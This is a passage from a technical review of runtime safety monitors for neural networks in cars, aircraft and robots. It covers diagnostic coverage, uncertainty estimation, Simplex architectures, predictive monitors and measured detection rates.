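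### Three meanings of coverage

In functional safety, coverage is the share of dangerous failures that a diagnostic detects. In selective classification, it is the share of inputs that the classifier accepts, so a monitor that never raises an alarm has a coverage of 100%. In conformal prediction, it is the share of prediction sets that contain the correct label.

Diagnostic coverage (DC) can be calculated from the results of selective classification. If the classifier accepts a share *c* of inputs, is wrong on a share *r* of those, and would be wrong on a share *e* of all inputs without a monitor, then

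DC = 1 − *c* × *r* / *e*

if every error is dangerous. In the table above, *c* is 90%, *r* is 1% and *e* is 4%, which again gives 77.5%.

Conformal coverage can be high even when diagnostic coverage is zero. Suppose a classifier makes 400 errors on 10,000 inputs, and a monitor raises an alarm whenever a 95% conformal set contains more than one label. If every set contains exactly one label, and that label is wrong only for the 400 errors, then 96% of the sets contain the correct label and the 95% guarantee holds. However, the monitor never raises an alarm, so it detects none of the errors.

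The result is very different if 1,000 of the sets contain two labels, one of them correct, and the network misclassified the inputs for 300 of these sets.

| | Every set holds one label | 1,000 sets hold two labels |
|---|---|---|
| Sets that contain the correct label (conformal coverage) | 96% | 99% |
| Inputs accepted (selective coverage) | 100% | 90% |
| Errors detected (diagnostic coverage) | 0% | 75% |

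Both cases satisfy the guarantee, which allows about 500 sets to omit the correct label. The network makes fewer errors than that.

To get a useful guarantee, engineers can choose an ε well below the network's error rate *e*. If every set includes the network's own answer, an undetected error leaves a set with a single wrong label. At most a share ε of all inputs can produce such a set, so diagnostic coverage is at least 1 − ε/*e*. With an error rate of 4%, an ε of 1% guarantees that the monitor catches at least 75% of errors on average, and an ε of 0.4% guarantees 90%. The guarantee does not limit the number of false alarms. It also averages over all errors, so the missed errors could all involve pedestrians at night.

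Boursinos and Koutsoukos choose ε for a different purpose. They look for the smallest value at which no set-aside image gets more than one label, because they want to interrupt the system as rarely as possible while keeping the error rate predictable. In one version of their traffic sign monitor, this value was 3.1%. On the test images, 3.1% of the sets omitted the correct label and none held more than one, so the alarm for multiple labels never sounded. (Some of the errors may have been empty sets, which the monitor reports separately.)

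With ε lowered to 1%, only 0.9% of the sets omitted the correct label, but the alarm sounded for 7.4% of the images. The monitor had mislabelled at most 3.1% of the images at the higher ε, so more than half of the alarms were for signs it had previously labelled correctly.

### Models that learn to predict errors

Engineers can also run a network on labelled data, mark each output as right or wrong, and train a second model to predict when the network will be wrong. *Introspective Perception for Mobile Robots* (2023) describes predictors that need only the raw sensor data, so they work even if the perception software is a closed product. The main difficulty is a shortage of errors to learn from. A network that is 99% accurate on 50,000 images provides only 500.

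One method that Henne and colleagues tested builds the error predictor into the network as an extra output *c* between 0 and 1. During training, the method replaces the network's probabilities *p* with *cp* + (1 − *c*)*y*, where *y* is the correct answer. A low *c* therefore reduces the penalty for a wrong prediction but adds a penalty of −log *c*. The network does best if *c* is low only for the images it would otherwise get wrong.

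In *Learning Run-time Safety Monitors for Machine Learning components* (2024), Vardal, Hawkins and colleagues degraded images to make up for the shortage of errors. They started with 4,110 pictures of speed limit signs, which a classifier read with 98% accuracy, and applied 25 combinations of haze and blur to each. They measured the classifier's accuracy for each combination. Above 70% the car may drive normally, between 40% and 70% it must slow down, and below 40% it must stop or hand over control. A second network learned to assign images to these three levels with 92% accuracy.

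The second network predicts how bad the conditions are, not whether a particular sign is misread, so the 92% is not diagnostic coverage. In conditions where the classifier is 75% accurate, the correct verdict is "drive normally" for every image, including the quarter that the classifier gets wrong. Always answering "drive normally" would have been right about 60% of the time, because 15 of the 25 combinations were in that category.

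Other predictors use the monitored network's activations. In *Detecting Neural Network Failures Through Spectral Analysis of Internal Activations* (July 2026), Arunan proposed that errors disturb the way activations change from layer to layer. The method records activations at five points in the image classifier ResNet-50 and treats them as signals. It describes each signal by its frequencies, by wavelets (which capture patterns at several scales) and by simple statistics such as the variance. A second network, about 5% of the classifier's size, then estimates the probability of an error. It learns first from ordinary mistakes, then from altered images and deliberate attacks.

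Arunan tested the method on errors in the CIFAR-10 photographs and reports an average AUROC of 79.0% over three training runs with different random starting points. The runs scored 90.9%, 96.2% and 50.0%. The last score is no better than guessing, and Arunan acknowledges that the training is unstable.

There are other reasons to be cautious about Arunan's results. Softmax confidence scored a surprisingly low 50.5% in the same test. Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, report 83% to 85% for softmax on three image classifiers, even though they used altered and unusual images. The data and networks differ, but the gap suggests that Arunan's baselines were unusually weak. Arunan also took both training and test examples from the CIFAR-10 validation set, so the scores may be too high. Finally, the average change in frequencies between layers was only 1.9% larger for errors than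 for correct outputs. Removing the frequency features raised the score of one run from 90.9% to 95.8%, although the two versions trained for different lengths of time.

Ferreira, Guerin and colleagues (2023), in *SENA*, found a more general obstacle: a misclassified image can produce more typical activations than a correctly classified one. For each class, their monitor stores typical activations from correctly classified training images and measures how far a new image's activations are from them. It sets its alarm threshold by comparing these distances for correctly classified and misclassified training images, but the two sets of distances overlapped considerably. In 38 experiments, the monitor tied for the best average rank on new kinds of object, but it raised many false alarms on blurred or otherwise altered images.

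Shin and Kim compared softmax confidence with 18 other existing detectors, and none was consistently better at predicting errors. Some detectors designed for unfamiliar inputs did much worse. A Mahalanobis detector had an AUROC of 0.81 on one network but only 0.42 on another, which is worse than random guessing.

Shin and Kim improved on softmax by adding a second signal. Softmax reduces all of a network's features to one number, so most small changes in the features leave it almost unchanged. Their method removes the main directions in which the features vary, since softmax already reflects most of that information. It then measures how typical the remainder is of the predicted class. Combining the two signals was at least as good as using softmax alone in 382 of 385 comparisons, but the gains were small. The average AUROC rose from 0.832 to 0.841 on one of the weaker networks and from 0.8537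 to 0.8545 on a stronger one. The method still misses an error if the image looks typical of the wrong class in every respect.

### Uncertainty when inputs change

A network that is well calibrated on familiar data is often poorly calibrated under new conditions. According to *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026), a large 2019 study found that adjusting a network's confidence after training was not enough when the data changed, while ensembles stayed better calibrated. Recent results mostly support this finding, although ensembles only partly solve the problem.

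*Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (2026) measures expected calibration error, which is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across outputs grouped by confidence. For a network with Monte Carlo dropout, this gap rose from 2 percentage points on ordinary CIFAR-10 images to 25 on severely corrupted ones, while accuracy fell from 94% to 58%. In both conditions, deep ensembles were the best calibrated of the methods tested.

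*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tests classifiers of satellite images. Temperature scaling made no useful difference under cloud, with a calibration error of 0.400 before scaling and 0.403 after, because the scaling constant came from clear images. Ensembles helped somewhat but left large errors. Replacing the usual final layer with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that provides its own uncertainty estimate, roughly halved the overconfidence under heavy cloud.

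Object detectors differ in how much their uncertainty rises when inputs differ from their training data. *Monte Carlo Stochastic Depth for Uncertainty Estimation in Deep Learning* (2026) took detectors trained on photographs and tested them on other inputs, including images of tattoos. The accuracy score of one detector, Faster R-CNN, fell by about 76%, and its entropy nearly doubled, from 0.80 to 1.57. Other detectors also became less certain but still appeared overconfident. Even a large rise in average uncertainty does not show that a monitor can pick out the errors, because the correct outputs may have become just as uncertain.

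*Data-Quality-Aware Fundus Classification with Anatomy-Guided Glaucoma Assessment and Cross-Dataset Evaluation* (2026) sets a confidence threshold for a classifier of eye images so that 95% of the accepted outputs should be correct, then tests the same threshold on two outside datasets.

| Test images | Accepted | Correct among accepted | Accepted but wrong, as a share of all images |
|---|---|---|---|
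| Same source | 88% | 94.7% | 4.7% |
| JSIEC | 67% | 85.0% | 10% |
| RFMiD | 59% | 66.5% | 20% |

The classifier rejected more of the outside images, as it should. But it also made so many more confident errors that the share of undetected errors doubled on one collection and quadrupled on the other. A clinic that relied on the original 95% target would have needed its own labelled images to detect this.

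### From uncertainty to failure modes

In a paper at DATE 2020, a conference on electronic design, Aravantinos and Schlicht observed that researchers often justified uncertainty estimates by appealing to safety but rarely explained the connection. They proposed treating an uncertainty estimate as a diagnostic for specific faults. The faults need to be specific because their consequences differ. For an object detector, "missed object" is too broad, so a missed pedestrian and a missed bicycle should count as separate faults, as should an orientation error of up to 5° and one of up to 10°.

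From this point of view, a fault is either present or absent, and the uncertainty value is only a tool for detecting it. Nobody can check whether an uncertainty of 0.3 is realistic for a single image, because there is no correct value to compare it with. Aravantinos and Schlicht therefore think the most promising approach is to choose a threshold for each type of fault, run the network on a test set, and count how many of the faults it catches, which gives the diagnostic coverage.

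Later work has carried out parts of this plan. Henne and colleagues proposed the remaining error rate, the share of all outputs that are confident but wrong, and the remaining accuracy rate, the share that are confident and correct. On handwritten digits, a threshold reduced the remaining error rate from 0.3% to less than 0.1%, so it caught at least about two-thirds of the errors. The remaining error rate still counts every error equally. *Architectural patterns for handling runtime uncertainty of data-driven models in safety-critical perception* (2022) instead defines uncertainty as the probability of a particular failure mode, such as an output that is too high. As with the gas meter, whether an error is dangerous can depend on its direction.

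*Tailored Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Learning Systems* (2022) offers a framework for developing and testing uncertainty estimates to meet each application's requirements. Henriksson's *Outlier Detection as a Safety Measure for Safety Critical Deep Learning* (2023) plots the error rate among accepted inputs against the share of inputs accepted, so that safety engineers can set requirements for a network in terms of these two quantities.

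*Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues, 2022) gives the most complete answer, as it includes failure detection in a calculation of the total risk. In its example, a network must recognise stop signs on German roads, and the probability that it misses one without a warning must stay below 0.2%. Some inputs will fall outside the intended conditions, for example if the car crosses into France. Engineers can't test a representative sample of these inputs, so Kläs and colleagues assume that the network fails on all of them. If such inputs make up 0.05% of the total, about 0.15% remains for undetected failures on German roads.

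Under these assumptions, a network that misses 1% of German stop signs needs a monitor that catches at least 85% of the misses. Kläs and colleagues also require high statistical confidence, so engineers would have to use a cautious lower estimate of the monitor's detection rate.

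## Simplex architectures and rule-based safety monitors

A Simplex architecture lets an untrusted controller, here the neural network, act only as long as a simpler, trusted controller could still take over and keep the system safe. Unlike uncertainty estimates and out-of-distribution detectors, it doesn't depend on determining whether the network is likely to be wrong. If the architecture works, engineers don't need to know why the network fails or how often.

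### The controller, the backup and the switch

In a car with a Simplex architecture, an untrusted controller, which may be a neural network, does the normal driving. A trusted backup is simple enough for engineers to verify, and may do nothing except brake hard. A monitor checks the car's state many times a second and decides which of the two is in control. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025) says the architecture was originally meant for testing new, complex controllers safely on critical equipment.

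The monitor must act before the system breaks a safety limit. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a car moving toward a wall at 100 miles per hour from two feet away. The car has not hit anything, so it is still in an allowed state, but no controller can prevent the crash. A state is recoverable if the backup could take over immediately and keep the system within its safety limits from then on. Which states are recoverable therefore depends on what the backup can do. For example, a car with stronger brakes can recover closer to the wall.

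Some designs correct the untrusted controller instead of replacing it. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* calls this shielding. A shield might reduce a steering command that is slightly too sharp and leave the network in control.

### The switching rule

The monitor can intervene only once per cycle, so it must ensure that the car will still be recoverable at the next check. It switches to the backup if one more cycle of the worst action the network is allowed to take would leave the backup unable to keep the car safe.

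Suppose a car travels at speed *v* towards a stationary obstacle at distance *d*. The backup brakes at *b*, a cycle lasts *T*, and the car can accelerate at up to *a*. In the worst case the network accelerates for the whole cycle. The car then covers *vT* + *aT*²/2 and reaches a speed of *v* + *aT*, from which the backup needs (*v* + *aT*)²/(2*b*) to stop. The network may stay in control only if

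*d* ≥ *vT* + *aT*²/2 + (*v* + *aT*)²/(2*b*)

At 20 m/s (72 km/h), with braking of 6 m/s², a cycle of 0.1 seconds and acceleration of up to 2 m/s², the car covers up to 2.01 metres during the cycle and reaches up to 20.2 m/s. Braking from that speed takes 34.00 metres, so the gap must be at least 36.01 metres. Immediate braking from 20 m/s would take 33.3 metres, so waiting one cycle adds about 2.7 metres to the stopping distance.

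If the gap passes the check, the car will still be recoverable at the next check, whatever the network does in between. If the gap fails, the backup takes over and can still stop the car in time, because the gap passed the previous check. A car that starts in a recoverable state therefore never hits the obstacle, provided the numbers in the rule are right.

*Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) describes a less cautious version that simulates the action the network actually proposes. If the network is already braking gently at 2 m/s², it can stay in control down to a gap of about 34.7 metres. When the result of an action is uncertain, the monitor can instead calculate every state the car might reach within one cycle and switch if any is unrecoverable.

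Either rule triggers only when there is danger, so it ignores errors that do not yet matter. If the network misses a pedestrian 60 metres ahead, the monitor does nothing until the pedestrian is about 36 metres away. The worst-case rule also overrides a network that has detected the pedestrian and is about to brake. Engineers may count this as a false alarm, although the car had to brake anyway.

### Automatic ground collision avoidance

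Fighter aircraft use a system of this kind in which the untrusted controller is the pilot. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) takes the aircraft's position from GPS and compares its projected path with a digital terrain map. If a crash is imminent, it rolls the wings level and pulls up. According to the US Air Force Research Laboratory, it starts this recovery at the last instant.

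Hobbs and colleagues describe a May 2016 case in which a student pilot in an F-16 lost consciousness in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 feet in less than ten seconds. The instructor, flying nearby, radioed the student three times to recover. Auto GCAS took over at about the time of the third call and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

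Air Combat Command, the part of the US Air Force that operates its fighters, reports that development testing included 103 flights and 1,670 automatic recoveries with no failures. This is strong evidence, but even if every recovery was an independent trial, it is compatible with a failure rate of up to about one in 560 at 95% confidence.

AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. It also estimates that the system can prevent 98% of the accidents in which a pilot flies a working F-16 into the ground. These accidents account for 75% of F-16 fatalities. If that estimate applies equally to deaths, the system could prevent about 74% of all F-16 fatalities, but not the rest, which have causes that a terrain map cannot show.

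Ground collision is a favourable case for a monitor because terrain doesn't move, surveyors can map it in advance, and the GPS receiver keeps working if the pilot loses consciousness. A car's monitor, by contrast, has to detect pedestrians with sensors, often in the same glare or fog that caused the network to miss them.

### Switching back and retraining

In the traditional design, the backup stays in control once it has taken over. This is reasonable for an emergency stop but prevents a delivery robot from finishing its route. Phan and colleagues' Neural Simplex architecture can return control to the network, which it retrains while the backup is in control.

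The condition for returning control to the network has to be stricter than the condition for leaving it in control, or the two controllers would alternate rapidly. Phan and colleagues simulated a small rover with a top speed of 0.8 m/s. At that speed, the backup took over if the rover's next move would bring it within 0.41 metres of an obstacle. The network regained control only when the nearest obstacle was at least 0.81 metres away, which guaranteed it several cycles before the backup could take over again.

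During a takeover, the network keeps proposing actions, but the rover does not carry them out. A simulator calculates where each would have led, and the training method heavily penalises any that would have made the state unrecoverable. The backup took over in 456 of 10,000 runs, and these takeovers provided about 71,000 training updates. Phan and colleagues then tested the network alone from 1,000 starting points. It proposed an unrecoverable action in 100 runs before retraining and in 8 afterwards, and the number of runs in which it reached its target rose from 865 to 970. Three million further steps of ordinary training helped less than this retraining, probably because the retraining concentrated on situations that the rover met. But the obstacles were always in the same places, so the test is weak evidence of how the network would perform in new surroundings.

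Phan and colleagues also simulated an artificial pancreas, which delivers insulin to people with diabetes. Its backup can only switch off the pump and cannot remove insulin the patient has already received. A deliberately undertrained network reached an unrecoverable state in all 1,000 test runs, but in none after 61 updates.

The penalty matters because the network has to learn from its own unsafe actions. In a separate test with a pendulum, Phan and colleagues replaced each unsafe action during training with one from the backup and trained the network on the replacement. The resulting networks still proposed an unrecoverable action in every test run, while networks penalized for their own unsafe actions proposed none.

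Phan and colleagues defined a failure as any violation of the monitor's own rule, so by definition the monitor missed none. Their results therefore cannot show whether retraining on the monitor's interventions reduces its diagnostic coverage.

### A backup without a proof

Proving in advance that a backup works can be hard, especially for a group of aircraft or a backup that is itself a neural network. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces this proof with a check during operation.

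In each cycle, the untrusted controller proposes one command, and the backup extends it into a complete plan. The plan must end in a state that is safe indefinitely, such as a car parked at the side of the road. The monitor simulates the plan. If the plan is safe throughout, the monitor stores it and carries out the first command. If the plan is unsafe or the simulation takes too long, the monitor continues with the last plan that passed. For the braking car, a suitable plan would be one cycle of the network's proposed command, followed by full braking until the car stops.

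Mehmood and colleagues prove that the system stays safe whatever either controller does, as long as it starts with a safe plan and the monitor never accepts an unsafe one. A monitor that rejected every new plan would meet these conditions but make the network useless. They therefore also prove that the network keeps full control if all its commands are recoverable, the backup finds a safe plan whenever one exists, and the monitor accepts every safe plan.

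The Black-Box architecture was tested on simulated F-16s that started in a circle and flew towards its centre. The backup used neural networks that compress a collision avoidance system designed mainly for two aircraft. When three aircraft flew using these networks alone, two came within 175 feet of each other. The Black-Box architecture kept all three at least 1,602 feet apart, and the required minimum was 1,500 feet. With 15 aircraft, the smallest distance was 1,500.5 feet, and the aircraft moved in a roundabout-like pattern that nobody had programmed.

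The architecture can also interfere less than a conventional safety system. When four aircraft used only the collision avoidance networks, they stayed safe but made large detours, and no two came closer than 5,342 feet. With the new architecture, the aircraft flew straighter paths and came within 1,600 feet of each other.

The drawback is the amount of computation required. On Mehmood and colleagues' laptop, the simulation ran about 55 times faster than real time for each aircraft. If it simulated 15 aircraft one after another, it could look only about seven seconds ahead in each two-second decision cycle. Aircraft that start 90,000 feet apart and fly toward each other at 807 feet per second take almost a minute to meet, so a real system might need to look much further ahead.

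### Does the network need to be trusted?

Hobbs and colleagues write that a verified mechanism of this kind guarantees safety whatever the primary controller does, and that engineers need not verify it again when that controller changes. This is the main attraction of Simplex for neural networks. The argument has four premises:

1. The monitor's readings match the true state of the car and its surroundings.
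2. Its model of how the car moves is right.
3. It switches in time.
4. The backup can keep the car safe from the state in which it takes over.

If all four premises hold, the car stays safe even if the network chooses actions at random. None of the premises is about the network, but the network can still affect whether they are true.

The check relies on accurate readings. Suppose the true gap in the braking example is 33 metres, but the monitor's sensor reads 10% too long and reports 36.3 metres. The reading passes the check because it exceeds 36.01 metres, but the car is already unrecoverable, since even immediate braking from 20 m/s takes 33.3 metres. If the network accelerates for one more cycle, the backup takes over with 31 metres left and the car hits the obstacle at about 22 km/h.

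Engineers can allow for this error if they know how large it can be. If readings are never more than 10% too long, the monitor should require a reading of at least 39.6 metres. But a margin doesn't help if the monitor misses the obstacle entirely. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* points out that if a pedestrian is missing from the system's description of the scene, later reasoning can be formally correct and still wrong about the world.

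This matters most when the monitor gets its list of obstacles from the camera network. The architecture then removes the need to trust the driving network, but the whole safety argument still depends on the camera network. Nesti and colleagues use a lidar instead of camera images for their rover's monitor. However, their driving network steers using the same lidar distances, so a lidar fault could give both wrong distances.

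The case studies provide little evidence about this premise. Phan and colleagues assume that both controllers know the system's full state, and Mehmood and colleagues give the monitor the correct positions in their aircraft tests.

The monitor needs an accurate model of the car's dynamics. On a wet road, the car might brake at only 4 m/s² and would need a gap of 53 metres to stop. A monitor designed for 6 m/s² would not trigger braking until the gap was 36 metres, and the car would hit the obstacle at about 42 km/h. Hobbs and colleagues accept that guarantees become invalid when the real system differs significantly from its model, and they recommend models that include uncertainty.

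Nesti and colleagues could not rely on a simple braking formula because their rover's wheels slipped on the corridor floor, so they found suitable distances by experiment. As the rover approached an obstacle, the monitor limited its speed to 1.5 m/s, then to 1 m/s, and finally stopped it. The rover stopped in time even when the controller commanded its top speed of about 3 m/s. These distances are well tested for that corridor, but a different floor would require new tests.

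They chose smaller distances at the sides because the corridor was only about two metres wide and larger ones would have caused many unnecessary stops. They justified this partly on the grounds that the network could not command more than 1 m/s, so this part of the safety argument relied on a property of the untrusted controller. In a simulated attack that doubled the network's speed commands, the monitor limited the rover's speed in several places and the rover still completed its course.

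**Switching in time.** The rule above assumes that the brakes work at full force immediately. If they take 0.3 seconds to respond, the car travels another 6 metres and needs a gap of about 42 metres.

Nesti and colleagues measured timing on a pendulum that a small neural network kept upright. The network ran on Linux, while the monitor and backup ran on a separate real-time operating system on the same chip. The control loop had to finish within 4 milliseconds, and the longest of 10,000 measurements was 3.976 milliseconds, so close to the limit that a rare delay could make the loop miss its deadline. The monitor also checked for missing outputs from the network, so it could treat a late output as a failure.

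The researchers left out the one-step-ahead check that the switching rule requires, partly because there was too little time to compute it. So the monitor switched only after the pendulum had left the region they had calculated to be recoverable. They considered this acceptable because the true recoverable region was larger, and they never saw the late switching cause a failure. A cardboard box thrown into the rover's path triggered a stop within one 100-millisecond cycle.

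In *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2025) tested a delivery robot that must stay within one metre of its planned path. They ran almost 1.2 million simulations of the backup controller to find the states from which it could return the robot to the path. For the states they accepted, the largest deviation was 0.681 metres. They subtracted 0.05 metres from this deviation, the distance the robot can travel in one cycle, and used the result to set the rule for switching to the backup controller.

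In later simulations on a track with sharp corners, the robot strayed up to 0.936 metres from the path. This was within its limit by only 6.4 centimetres, because the earlier simulations had not covered such corners. Without the backup, the learned controller in this test, whose training Jäger and colleagues had deliberately cut short, strayed up to 2.753 metres.

The robot lost most of its speed advantage, however. A fully trained network averaged 0.730 m/s on the same track by itself but 0.492 m/s with the backup and monitor, while the backup alone averaged 0.490 m/s. After each switch, the backup kept control for at least 12.45 seconds, or about 6 metres of a track with sides 7.5 to 10 metres long. A standard controller without learning averaged 0.949 m/s and stayed within 0.734 metres of the path, so there was little reason to use the network on this track.

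### When changes to the network matter

Terrosi and colleagues found in simulation that a lidar monitor with a similar braking rule became less effective as the driving network improved. This does not contradict Hobbs and colleagues' claim that engineers need not repeat the verification. If all four premises held, a monitor would prevent every crash that its network could cause, even after retraining. Terrosi and colleagues' monitor missed some crashes, and which ones depended on the situations that each version of the network got into.

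Engineers can therefore reuse a proof about the switching rule after retraining, but not a measured coverage below 100%. A new network might drive faster on wet roads or pass closer to pedestrians whom the lidar detects poorly, and the premises would then fail more often. Hobbs and colleagues say that run time assurance does not remove the need for some confidence in the primary controller.

### Monitors that forecast violations

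The Simplex rule is based on the worst thing the network could do next. A predictive monitor instead forecasts what the system will probably do and raises an alarm if the forecast breaks a safety rule. If the car is 35 metres from the obstacle and already braking hard, the Simplex rule would still switch to the backup. A predictive monitor could leave the network in control, but its forecast may be wrong.

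Lin, Dutta and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios*, built such a monitor for two simulated cars. They wrote the safety rule in signal temporal logic, a formal language for describing how quantities change over time. The rule required the car to stay more than a distance *c* from every obstacle for the next five time steps. The monitor scores a forecast by its smallest distance to any obstacle minus *c*, so a negative score means a predicted violation.

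A neural network forecasts the car's path from its last five positions, speeds and headings. The score is the smallest predicted distance minus *c*, and the monitor raises an alarm if it is below a safety margin, which grows when recent forecasts have been too optimistic. For example, if *c* is 0.3 metres and the smallest predicted distance is 0.42 metres, the score is 0.12 metres. With a margin of 0.15 metres, the monitor raises an alarm even though the forecast contains no violation. Lin and colleagues adjust the margin with a form of conformal prediction that still works when conditions change. They also train more forecasting networks on situations where the original one made large errors, and the monitor selects the most suitable network as it runs.

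One car, with a damaged or noisy lidar, drove through a square of hallways. The other raced among up to five vehicles, although its controller had trained with only one. Lin and colleagues measured recall, the share of violations that the monitor predicted, and precision, the share of alarms that were correct. They compared the full monitor with one that used the original forecasts without a margin.

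| Test condition | Recall, forecast only | Recall, full monitor | Precision, forecast only | Precision, full monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five lidar rays missing | 0.48 | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.76 |
| Strong lidar noise | 0.79 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.79 |
| Up to five other vehicles | 0.82 | 0.98 | 0.71 | 0.59 |

The full monitor missed far fewer violations but raised more false alarms. Additional training was essential for the damaged lidar, where adjusting the margin alone gave a recall of only 0.56. These results support Lin and colleagues' argument that a monitor should predict danger directly instead of looking for unfamiliar inputs.

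Recall is close to diagnostic coverage here, but it includes only violations of the chosen distance rule and does not require the alarm to come early enough to act on. The full monitor raised its alarms an average of 4.75 to 4.93 steps before a violation, out of a possible five. If a step lasted 0.1 seconds, that would be about half a second. The car in the braking example needs 3.3 seconds to stop from 20 m/s, so its monitor would have to forecast much further ahead or use a distance that increases with speed.

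Precision would also be much lower on real roads, where violations are rarer than in these tests. In the race with up to five other vehicles, 59% of alarms were correct. If violations were a thousand times rarer and false alarms stayed as frequent, only about one alarm in 700 would be correct.

Lin and colleagues assume that the monitor receives error-free data on the map, the car's state and the obstacles. In the hallway tests, the controller steered with missing or noisy lidar data, while the monitor received the car's true position. The recall of 0.94 to 0.98 therefore measures how well the monitor forecasts collisions with obstacles included in its data. The forecast would omit a pedestrian whom the sensors missed.

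## Measured detection rates of monitors

Few studies of neural network monitors report diagnostic coverage by name, but many contain the numbers needed to calculate it. *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues, 2022) defines three measures that make this calculation easy. Safety gain is the hazard a monitor removes, residual hazard is the hazard that remains, and availability cost is the useful work the system loses because of the monitor.

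### From safety gain to diagnostic coverage

In the general definition, engineers give each network output a safety score and a mission score, based on its consequences. Adding the monitor raises the average safety score by the safety gain (SG) and lowers the average mission score by the availability cost (AC). Residual hazard (RH) is the average gap between the monitored system's safety score and that of a system whose network is always right.

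These measures become simple counts if every wrong output is equally dangerous and every correct alarm prevents the harm. SG is then the share of all outputs that are wrong and rejected, RH the share that are wrong and accepted, and AC the share that are correct and rejected. The monitor either rejects or accepts each wrong output, so SG + RH is the network's error rate and

DC = SG / (SG + RH)

The false alarm rate is AC / (1 − SG − RH), because its denominator includes only correct outputs. For example, if a network is wrong on 200 of 1,000 images and a monitor rejects 150 of the wrong outputs and 80 of the correct ones, SG is 15%, RH is 5% and AC is 8%. The diagnostic coverage is then 75% and the false alarm rate is 10%.

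The fraction of the hazard that a monitor removes is no longer a detection rate if its alarms can cause harm. Guerin and colleagues tested a monitor for a drone that has lost track of its position and must choose a landing area from a camera image. The monitor examines each candidate area at higher resolution and rejects it if it seems to contain a road or building. It caught 80.5% of the unsafe candidates but removed only 34% of the hazard, as judged by where the drone came down. It sometimes rejected a good area when there was no alternative, and the drone then opened a parachute wherever it was. A monitor that did this often enough would have a negative safety gain.

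The measured detection rate also depends on whether one counts frames or accidents. In another of their tests, a simulated car had to brake for a pedestrian who stepped out from between parked cars, in 53 runs with smoke, glare and other image disturbances. The monitor stopped the car if the image had too little contrast or a detected object appeared too suddenly to be plausible. Across individual frames, it caught 76% of the detector's errors and rejected about 9% of the correct outputs, but it prevented half of the accidents. Only about eight runs ended in an accident without the monitor, so the accident figure is compatible with a true coverage anywhere from 16% to 84%.

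### Three monitors for runway detection

In April 2026, Dario and colleagues used the same three measures to compare monitors for their runway detection network, a small, fast object detector called YOLOv5-n. They trained the network on 6,410 synthetic images of 22 runways and tested it on 2,212 synthetic images of 79 other runways, with one runway in each image.

They count an image as an error if the network misses the runway or draws a box that doesn't match it. To match, the overlap between the drawn box and the true one must be at least 70% of the area that the two boxes cover together. By this strict standard, the network was wrong on 20.2% of the test images, or about 447. Some of these errors would be harmless in flight, so the results below are coverage of all errors, not only dangerous ones. (The network's reported recall of 78.1% would imply at least 21.9% errors. The two figures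 may come from different confidence settings.)

The domain monitor compares the aircraft's position and angles with the limits of a normal approach, such as a distance of at most three nautical miles. The input monitor calculates four properties of the image, including brightness and the amount of edges, and rejects the image if any of them is extreme compared with the training data. The feature monitor is a box monitor that reads values from the network's last layer before the output. When Dario and colleagues combined monitors, they rejected an image if any monitor raised an alarm.

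| Monitors | SG | RH | AC | Errors caught | False alarm rate | All images rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domain | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% | 23% | 20% | 20.5% |
| Input | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% | 20% | 19% | 19.1% |
| Feature | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% | 20% | 8% | 10.6% |
| Domain and input | 7.4% | 12.7% | 27.5% | 37% | 34% | 34.9% |
| Domain and feature | 7.4% | 12.7% | 20.3% | 37% | 25% | 27.7% |
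| Input and feature | 7.1% | 13.1% | 20.2% | 35% | 25% | 27.3% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% | 48% | 39% | 40.8% |

All three monitors together caught 48% of the errors but wrongly rejected 31% of all images, which is 39% of those the network classified correctly. They rejected 40.8% of the images in total. Rejecting that many at random would catch about 40.8% of the errors, so the monitors added only seven percentage points. The network was still wrong on 17.7% of the images they accepted, compared with 20.2% without the monitors.

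The domain and input monitors did only slightly better than random rejection, and the difference could be chance. The feature monitor was clearly better, catching 20% of the errors while rejecting about 11% of the images. Ferreira, Guiochet and colleagues (2021), in *Benchmarking Safety Monitors for Image Classifiers with Machine Learning*, had already tried three monitors on 79 test sets and found them no more accurate than a random one.

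The domain monitor enforces the approach limits, but those limits are only weakly related to this network's errors. The network was wrong on about 22% of the images outside the limits and just under 20% of those inside.

If the input monitor's limits cut off 1% (the study's example value) at each end of each of its four ranges, it should reject at most 8% of images that resemble the training data. It rejected 19%, so the new runways probably look different from the old ones without being much harder for the network.

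Dario and colleagues present the three monitors as complementary, and each caught errors that the others missed. Together they caught 48% of errors, close to the 51% expected if their alarms were independent. The false alarms also accumulated, and the researchers conclude that the monitors reject too many correct outputs for use in safety-critical systems.

Engineers can reduce false alarms by requiring monitors to agree. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) uses one monitor for a robot's observations and another for its planned actions. The monitors caught 91% of failures when both had to raise an alarm. They caught all failures when an alarm from either was enough, but false alarms were very frequent.

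### Corrupted images

Dario and colleagues then altered the test images in five ways, at three strengths each. They left the flight data unchanged, so the domain monitor could not react and they tested only the other two. These are some of the results, converted to detection and false alarm rates:

| Images | Network errors | Input monitor: errors caught | Input monitor: false alarm rate | Feature monitor: errors caught | Feature monitor: false alarm rate |
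|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 20% | 20% | 19% | 20% | 8% |
| Strong brightness | 61% | 100% | 100% | 34% | 25% |
| Strong fog | 29% | 96% | 94% | 27% | 13% |
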